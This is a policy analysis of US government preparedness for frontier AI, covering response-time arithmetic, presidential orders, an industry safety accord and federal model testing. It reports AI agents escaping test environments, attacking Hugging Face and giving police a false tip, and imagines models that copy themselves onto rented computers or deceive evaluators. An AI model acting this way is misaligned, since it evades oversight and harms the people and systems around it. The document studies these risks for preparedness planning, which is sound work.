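# Is the US Government Prepared for Advanced AI?

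## What preparedness means and which parts of government are involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and hold most of the technical knowledge about them. The US federal government has intelligence agencies, a cyber defence agency and a small centre for testing AI models, but Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. Whether the government is prepared for advanced AI depends on whether these bodies, with the powers and staff they have, could find out that a frontier model had become dangerous, judge how serious the danger was and act in time.

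*Preparedness*, a training page from the federal disaster agency FEMA, takes its definition from a presidential directive. Preparedness is the work to "plan, organize, equip, train, and exercise" so that a government can prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from the gravest threats. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) narrows this for AI to predicting, detecting or preventing time-sensitive emergencies. Since time is limited, preparedness in this sense is the ability to complete four steps before harm becomes irreversible: notice the danger, assess it, decide on a measure, and act. Together these steps form the response chain.

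A government can have a policy and still be unprepared. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In its preparations, the government still failed to anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

People can favour preparedness without favouring regulation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to build up its awareness of AI risks, its ability to change policy quickly and its incident response, but CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) openly opposes burdensome rules. Regulation also doesn't guarantee preparedness. A strict law requiring companies to report accidents achieves little if nobody who receives the reports can trace the cause and contain the damage, as Mengesha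 and colleagues argue about the reporting laws now in force in Europe and California.

### The response chain as a sum

The time a response takes is the total of its steps:

T = notice + assess + decide + act

Let T be the time from the first detectable sign of danger, whether or not anyone has seen it, until a government measure takes effect. Let W be the time from that same sign until irreversible harm. The response is in time only if T is shorter than W.

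In a hypothetical case, a company's new model can write working attack code for a controller that many water utilities use, if the user knows how to bypass the model's safeguards. The first evidence of this appears in the company's logs on day 0. Staff find it and tell a federal agency on day 9. Government testers need 12 days to reproduce the result and judge how serious it is. Officials then spend 10 days deciding which agency will lead and what to ask for, and the company and the utilities take another 14 days to restrict the model and patch the controllers. T is 9 + 12 + 10 + 14, or 45 days.

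If criminals would need 60 days to do lasting damage with the same trick, the government responds with 15 days to spare. If they would need only 30, it responds 15 days late, and even an instant decision would not have been enough, since the other three steps take 35 days. Now suppose a plan had named the lead agency beforehand, so that deciding took 1 day, and a tested channel to the utilities had cut acting to 6 days. T would fall to 28 days, just under the 30 available. Preparation can also increase W, for example by ensuring that utilities can run their pumps by hand.

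The sum shows where the time goes. It isn't a forecasting model, because nobody knows W in advance, real steps overlap, and officials often act on part of the evidence while testers are still gathering the rest. It also treats every weakness as a delay, but if no agency has the power to take a necessary step, the chain never finishes.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a related test on paper, using scenarios such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers. For each government capability, they asked whether a competent state could field it within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation. They judged that it generally could not for all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. The evidence is thin because the team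 rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities it had listed, relied on its own members for the ratings, and assumed a generic government rather than measuring the American one. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that officials could improvise a response.

### Three kinds of danger

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), names three catastrophic harms: cyberattacks, the misuse of biological weapons and the loss of human control. CNAS lists much the same harms. The three differ in how much time they leave to respond.

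**AI-enabled cyberattack.** A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Anthropic previewed such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and says it has found thousands of vulnerabilities. The model can also work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. W may then be days or less.

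Much of the damage can be repaired, though, which lengthens W for the harm that counts. A hospital, for example, can restore its records from a backup. But a backup can't undo the theft of data, and the worst such theft is probably that of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A thief with a copy can run it where no American agency can switch it off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks governments to help protect weights beforehand.

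**Help with biological weapons.** A model could guide someone through parts of making a dangerous pathogen. Wasil and colleagues imagine users who bypass the safeguards of a public model. Such users must still obtain materials, grow the agent and release it, so weeks or months may pass between the first suspicious conversation and an attack. Most of W falls before the pathogen is released, when the signs of danger are faint. Once a contagious disease is spreading, it can't be patched the way software can.

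**Systems acting without authorisation.** AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little human prompting, sometimes do things that their operators never approved. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that one agent gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. The most extreme case would be a system that people can no longer shut down.

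W is hardest to guess here because the system may hide the signs of danger, and little of the window might remain by the time anyone could detect them. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a model speeds up its developer's AI research tenfold while its evaluators admit they could not tell whether it was deceiving them.

Existing institutions also help more with some of these dangers than with others. Mengesha and colleagues found in their pilot that a government could field several capabilities for cyber and biological crises without special preparation, presumably because states already have network defenders and epidemiologists. They found much less that a government could use against loss of control. W also need not stay fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that if AI systems sped up AI research itself, governments would have less time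 to adapt, and that they should therefore work on their response times now.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and agreements

How fast the government can decide and act depends a good deal on the legal instrument in its hands.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it can bind | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Companies, individuals, agencies and, within constitutional limits, states | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
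| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | Whoever falls under that statute | The agency withdraws it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; others only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over them | A president revokes it, or Congress or a court voids it |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency or the White House, with a company | In practice, a company that chooses to keep to it | Either side walks away |

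Regulations usually take a long time because an agency ordinarily publishes a draft and hears comments first. An agency can move faster where a statute already gives it the power to act. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rented restricted AI chips through data centres abroad. Commerce could do this because it already controls exports.

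The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service paper. Lawyers still accept the power as part of the office. A valid order has the force of law, but the sitting president can revoke it. For example, George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in 2009, according to the service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

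President Trump's AI order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has limits typical of executive orders. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress has provided, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. Its section on frontier models also cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The limits are even clearer in an order of September 2026, which makes agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but only in documents that no statute governs. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that this order keeps the definition of AI that Congress wrote.

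Much of the current system depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a safety pact at the White House, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. CNAS expects companies to share less information voluntarily as openness becomes less in their interest.

So a tool the government can use quickly may not give it enough power. A president can sign an order in an afternoon and still lack the power to make a company withdraw a model. A statute can supply that power, but Congress may need months or years to pass one. An agreement depends on the company, which may act very quickly or not at all. A power that Congress grants before a crisis adds nothing to T, but one it has to debate during the crisis probably makes the response late.

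### Who can do what

**Commerce** houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that are mostly voluntary. NIST includes the government's main AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the centre's tasks at the time of that renaming, including unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has about $10 million a year and cannot order a company to do anything.

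**The National Security Agency (NSA)** is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under the June 2026 White House order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests used to make that decision are classified.

**Homeland Security** acts mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the networks of civilian federal agencies. CISA can issue binding directives to those agencies. It can offer tools and guidance to a private hospital or a local water company, but it has no comparable general power to give them orders. The same order gives the Treasury the lead in setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws and distribute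 patches.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can pursue a company that deceives customers about a product's safety, usually after the fact. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

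**Congress** writes statutes, controls spending and can summon officials and executives to testify. It can also preempt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January, with a Republican president still in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

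**The states** matter because they acted first. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. States can bind companies that do business within their borders, but they have no intelligence agencies and little say over national security. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He objects to a proposed three-year federal bar on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

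**The president** can direct the executive agencies and settle disputes between them, which makes the White House the natural place for the "decide" step. Several White House offices work on AI: the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on technology, the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy, the National Security Council staff handle security crises, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees spending. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce.

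That same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that its charter covers how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and how it could respond better "under existing authorities". Asking Congress for new powers would go beyond that charter.

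## Presidential AI policy since 2023: the documents and the people in charge

The Super Intelligence Force took over a policy that had already changed direction twice in three years. In 2023, Joe Biden used a 1950 defence law to make AI developers report on their largest models. Donald Trump ended that requirement on the day he returned to office and made the race with China central to policy. In 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments, his administration also began asking companies for safety measures, but it has mostly left the companies to carry out and check those measures themselves.

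### Order 14110 and the duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and gives agencies dozens of tasks, many with deadlines. Section 4.2, the most important part for frontier models, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or clearly intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

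The order defined this as a general-purpose model of at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: a model that helps non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that escapes human control through deception. RAND and CNAS list similar dangers. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept ordinary users from using its dangerous ability.

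A company had to report what it was training and how it protected the training run from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and how the model had done in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on bioweapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

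Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before its training ends, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where one operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report too, once a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The two thresholds fit together:

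10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the same run would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model within weeks.

The reporting duty mattered for the first step of the response chain because most signs of danger appear once a model exists, while a report on a planned training run reaches the government earlier. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A small, efficiently trained model can be more dangerous than a large one and still fall below the threshold. Section 4.2 also required only reporting and gave Commerce no power to halt a training run or block a release.

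The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct parts of industry for national defence. In late January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce was using the act to compel reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Much of the rest of section 4 dealt with protecting critical infrastructure and government software. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the assessment every year. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks. The Defense Department and Homeland Security each had 180 days to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Homeland Security also had to incorporate NIST's voluntary risk framework into guidelines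 for infrastructure operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of them compulsory.

A year later, in October 2024, Biden added a national security memorandum, an instruction to the security agencies with much the same force as an order. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists two aims, using AI for national security and fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The memorandum made the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the companies' main point of contact in government. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers cooperated. The NSA had 120 days to become able to run fast, classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks.

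By the end of 2024, the government had recently begun requiring AI companies to give it early information and had drawn up a plan for evaluating that information. Testing was still voluntary for the companies, and a new president could end the reporting requirement.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Companies no longer had to report their training runs, and none of Trump's documents described below restores that requirement. The first models that outside researchers believe were trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out within weeks of the revocation, so the requirement ended about when it would have started to produce regular reports.

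Some of Biden's work remained in place after his order was revoked. NIST's guidance was still available, and the testing institute continued under a new name. But three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, telling agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also gave his science, AI and national security advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

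The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. Its summary page, *AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and names the plan's three pillars: faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security abroad. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, highlights the defensive side of the third pillar, which relies on export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening against foreign adversaries. The plan lists more than 90 actions and usually names an agency to carry them out, but it seldom sets a date.

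A small part of the plan deals with safety, but its proposals there are concrete. It recommended that CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended that Homeland Security set up a centre where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related threats. On incidents, it recommended that standards for emergency response teams take account of AI and that CISA revise its playbooks, the step-by-step guides that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack.

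These ideas had support in both parties. A bipartisan House task force had earlier made 89 recommendations. In its charter for a January 2026 hearing on the plan, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many of these recommendations, including those on evaluation, matched the plan.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of it into effect. According to the administration's list, they covered exports of American AI, permits for data centres, and "woke AI" in the federal government. None of them covered evaluation or incident response.

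The government still made progress on evaluating AI models. CAISI's evaluations and its agreements with developers are roughly what the plan had called for. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 then gave the NSA a formal role in evaluating models, much like the one laid out in Biden's memorandum.

Work on incident response lagged. The June order's clearinghouse for software flaws does some of what the proposed information centre was meant to do. But on 12 November 2026, nearly 16 months after the plan, officials were still discussing national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents, according to CNA. By then, OpenAI's agents had already attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Reporting by developers differs slightly from the plan's items, which concerned the people who respond to an attack, but those people can't start until somebody reports it.

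### The campaign against state laws

The federal government had no binding rules for frontier models, but some states were writing them. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (JD Supra, *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order rests on the premise that a "patchwork" of state rules holds back innovation more than a light national standard would. Start-ups are the main example, because small companies can least afford to comply with 50 sets of rules.

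The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to form a team that would challenge state AI laws in court. Commerce had 90 days to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The FTC had 90 days to explain how federal consumer protection law might override state rules. The president's advisers had to draft a bill that would replace state AI laws with a national framework but leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

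Attorney General Pam Bondi created a task force to challenge state AI regulations on 9 January 2026, a day before her deadline. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's view that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported opposition from both parties. The FTC issued its proposed statement in July 2026, about four months after its deadline.

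The draft for Congress followed in March 2026 as a set of legislative recommendations that the White House called a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The White House mainly asked Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on developers. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. As of July 2026, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted.

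A single federal standard could well improve preparedness. A company would report a danger once, to an agency with access to intelligence, instead of sending different forms to different states. But the administration began attacking state laws before a federal standard existed to replace them. If a court struck down California's law on frontier developers tomorrow, those developers would lose a binding duty, with no federal one to take its place.

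### A new name and an accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump issued two documents about AI, including the order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term. The order was meant to improve the technology's public image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

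The order has little bearing on preparedness. It contains one task with a deadline. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term and work out which statutes might need changing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that when the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, the office got a new logo and web address but kept its existing programmes and contracts.

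The other, more important document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, is not among the six companies.

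Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for signs that the models are breaking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

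In the water utility case from the previous section, the company took nine days to tell a federal agency what it had in its logs. Under the accord, better monitoring might have caught the danger during training, before any customer used the model, and an auditor might have noticed that nobody was reading the logs. But reports go no further than the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers includes notifying a federal agency, so the same delay or a much longer one could still happen.

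The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord seems to have had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met the signatories and agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

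This is real progress, since outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. But the order is odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against, and the boards will review compliance at about the time those standards come into being. A first review on that schedule can confirm that the controls exist, but it can hardly establish whether they work.

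### Do the documents amount to a national strategy?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has a useful test for this. In 2004, when it was reviewing the government's strategies against terrorism, it set out six characteristics of a good national strategy. Such a strategy explains its purpose and scope, defines the problem and assesses the risks, and sets goals with ways to measure progress. It also estimates what the work will cost, assigns roles, and explains how everyone involved will carry it out. GAO judged whether each strategy addressed a characteristic fully, partly or not at all. Applied to the AI documents, the same scale gives roughly this result:

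| Characteristic | Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Measures of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Yes: eight principles and detailed definitions | Yes: global dominance, under three pillars | Partly: the Force has a broad mission, and the accord covers six companies |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Yes: defines dangerous models and orders yearly risk reviews of infrastructure | Partly: treats foreign competition as the main problem and recommends tests for other risks | Not yet: the Force's risk assessment is due in February 2027 |
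| Goals and measures | Partly: many dated tasks, few measures of whether they reduced risk | Partly: more than 90 actions, few dates or measures | Partly: dates for company controls, no measure of safety |
| Resources | No: agencies work with the money they have | No: no costs or budget | No: the Force has no public budget |
| Roles | Yes: a named official for nearly every task | Mostly: agencies named for most actions | Partly: one leader, but an unclear split with Commerce and the NSA |
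| Implementation | Partly: a firm schedule, cut short by the revocation | Partly: three orders at once, other items left to agencies | Partly: depends on companies keeping their word |

Order 14110 comes closest to meeting all the criteria. It fails on resources, but any executive order would, because only Congress can provide money. The Action Plan's goals are clear, but its timelines are vague. The problem with the autumn 2026 measures is that the administration settled on company self-audits in September, before receiving its own assessment of the risks, which is due in February.

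Together, the documents don't form a strategy either, because the later ones mostly don't build on the earlier ones. Trump revoked Biden's order instead of amending it. GAO's sixth characteristic also covers how a strategy fits with the work of other levels of government, but since December 2025 the federal government has been trying to overturn state AI laws. The most durable piece is the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress made law in January 2021. It coordinates federal AI research whoever is president, but it was not written for emergencies.

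A poor score suggests that, in an emergency, officials would have to settle questions of money and authority that a strategy would have settled in advance, which would lengthen the "decide" step. But a government can score well and still be unprepared, as Britain's experience with pandemic planning shows.

### From David Sacks to the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's first AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom he chose in December 2024, before taking office. Sacks advised on both AI and cryptocurrency, and he helped write the Action Plan. He served as a special government employee, a status that allows someone to keep a private career but limits government work to 130 days a year. That arrangement works for drafting policy but would work much less well in a crisis, which could come when the adviser is not on duty.

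Full-time officials lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its head, Jay Clayton, became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He is the second person Trump has asked to oversee AI across the administration. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press.

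These choices make some sense because Clayton can see classified intelligence about foreign AI programmes, Michael works with the military's AI, Ferguson can bring cases against companies, and Kupor can help agencies hire people who understand the technology. The direct line to the president should also speed up decisions when agencies disagree.

The leaders of the Force whom Trump named include nobody from Commerce, where CAISI tests models, from Homeland Security, where CISA defends civilian networks, or from the public health agencies. If the first emergency were biological, the Force would have to bring in the relevant experts after the emergency had begun. All four leaders already have other demanding jobs. The White House has published no budget for the Force, and it is hard to tell whether the Force has its own staff or borrows people from elsewhere.

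If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the Force's report is due on 1 February 2027. At the 12 November meeting, where Michael spoke as vice chair, members also discussed how banks, power companies and other businesses could tell the government about attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reporting an attack may expose them to lawsuits. CNA noted that one existing protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, would expire in December. The law lets companies monitor their networks and share threat information in ways that wiretapping rules might otherwise forbid. Only Congress can renew it, though the Force can support renewal.

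The meeting on 3 December showed the Force working on a possible danger. AI companies had recently made discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Officials and companies repeated the government's judgement that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't check that judgement without the underlying analysis. But it shows that the government had assessed a new AI capability, reached a view and shared it with the companies, as the second step of the response chain requires.

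The Justice Department announced its own task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on 5 November, based on a 13 October memo. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists its six jobs. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases about AI, keeps investigations from conflicting, recommends priorities and acts as the contact for Clayton's group. It also takes over the January team that was challenging state laws. Its sixth job is to write guidance on prosecutions and advise on new laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Two senior Justice officials chair the task force, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division have seats.

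According to the memo, the threat comes from misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The memo does not mention a model that breaks into a network without anyone telling it to, although prosecutors could perhaps treat the company behind such a model as one of the "corporate actors" that the memo also covers.

Prosecutors must, on request, notify the task force before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. Bracewell expects this coordination to slow investigations somewhat and to give defence lawyers a second office to lobby. If an investigation concerned an attack still in progress, each notice would add to T.

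### The case for letting companies police themselves

The administration's case begins with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump has argued, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". On this view, the greatest danger is that a hostile state builds the most capable systems, so anything that slows American companies, including safety rules, makes the country less safe. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a related argument for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord makes each company responsible for safe development. The companies know their models best and can change a procedure in a week, while a regulation takes months or years.

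The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. The accord's signatories have until 31 December, 93 days after they signed, to hire auditors. Order 14110 gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, and Commerce had begun by about that deadline. A government that already has the legal power can evidently move as fast as the companies have here. The argument about China is stronger, but it applies mainly to rules that delay a release or forbid a line of research. Reporting a break-in within a few days would take a frontier developer very little time.

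The critics' best evidence is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of further breakouts by AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face. CNA reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the breakouts. The companies' own controls were supposed to catch these incidents, and the companies were not required to tell the government quickly. If W is a matter of days, as it may be for a cyberattack, a disclosure that takes weeks comes too late for a response to work. Lawmakers from both parties have called for more action. Their main objection to the accord is that a company can break its promise without penalty, and the public might never find out.

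Defenders of the accord can reply that the companies eventually disclosed these incidents, mostly without a legal duty to do so, and that outside auditors should make concealment harder. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of review. He is an interested party, but he has a point, since no document before September committed all of these companies to external audits. Congress could also write these shared promises into law later, and a rule that the largest companies already follow would be easier to pass.

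Better coordination inside the government is probably the most solid gain of the autumn. A standing group with a known leader, a line to the president and regular meetings with the companies could plausibly save most of the 10 days that officials spent deciding in the water case. But the gain is limited to making decisions faster. Nothing in the accord or in what the White House has announced about the Force would let Clayton compel an unwilling company to withdraw a dangerous model.

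## How the government tests frontier models

Somebody has to assess how dangerous a model is before officials can sensibly restrict it. Under the White House accord, the companies and the auditors they hire will do much of that assessment. Within the federal government, CAISSI does most of the unclassified testing. This small centre has developed careful methods but needs the companies' permission to use them on unreleased models.

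### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the centre within NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. NIST also lists a pre-release model test that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name. An article by the engineering society ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's priorities also changed. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas, three of which concern the spread of American AI or competition with China. The centre continued to test American models.

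The second renaming followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026. NIST last edited its main AI page the day after the order. The page dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST sets out the centre's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and they are much the same as in June 2025. The centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST doesn't name loss of human control among them.

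NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations in a press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Some covered advanced models that were still unreleased. But the agreements also provide for testing after release, so the figure doesn't mean that the government checked 40 models before the public could use them. Only a handful of the results are public.

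### How an evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the centre's method in detail. GLM-5.2 is a language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run it.

The centre needs an agreement with the developer before it can test an unreleased American model, because the developer controls the weights. It needed no permission to test GLM-5.2, which it downloaded from Hugging Face. It ran the model on its own cloud servers, so its test questions never passed through Z.ai's service.

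The testers next have to decide which safeguards to leave on. Some are trained into the model, which refuses certain requests. Others are part of the system around it, such as software that scans conversations and blocks dangerous ones. To measure what American models could do, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards off, because a blocked answer reveals little about ability. It tested the safeguards themselves on the versions that the public gets. CAISI never removed the refusals trained into a model, so its capability scores may be somewhat low.

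Then the testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger. One of CAISI's cyber tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark (standardised test) from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 markers of progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of available markers the model reaches.

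Every model gets the same budget, which on ExploitBench is 300 messages per task. Small choices in the set-up can change the result. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies, so a careless tester could mistake a badly configured model for a weak one. CAISI checked its own set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

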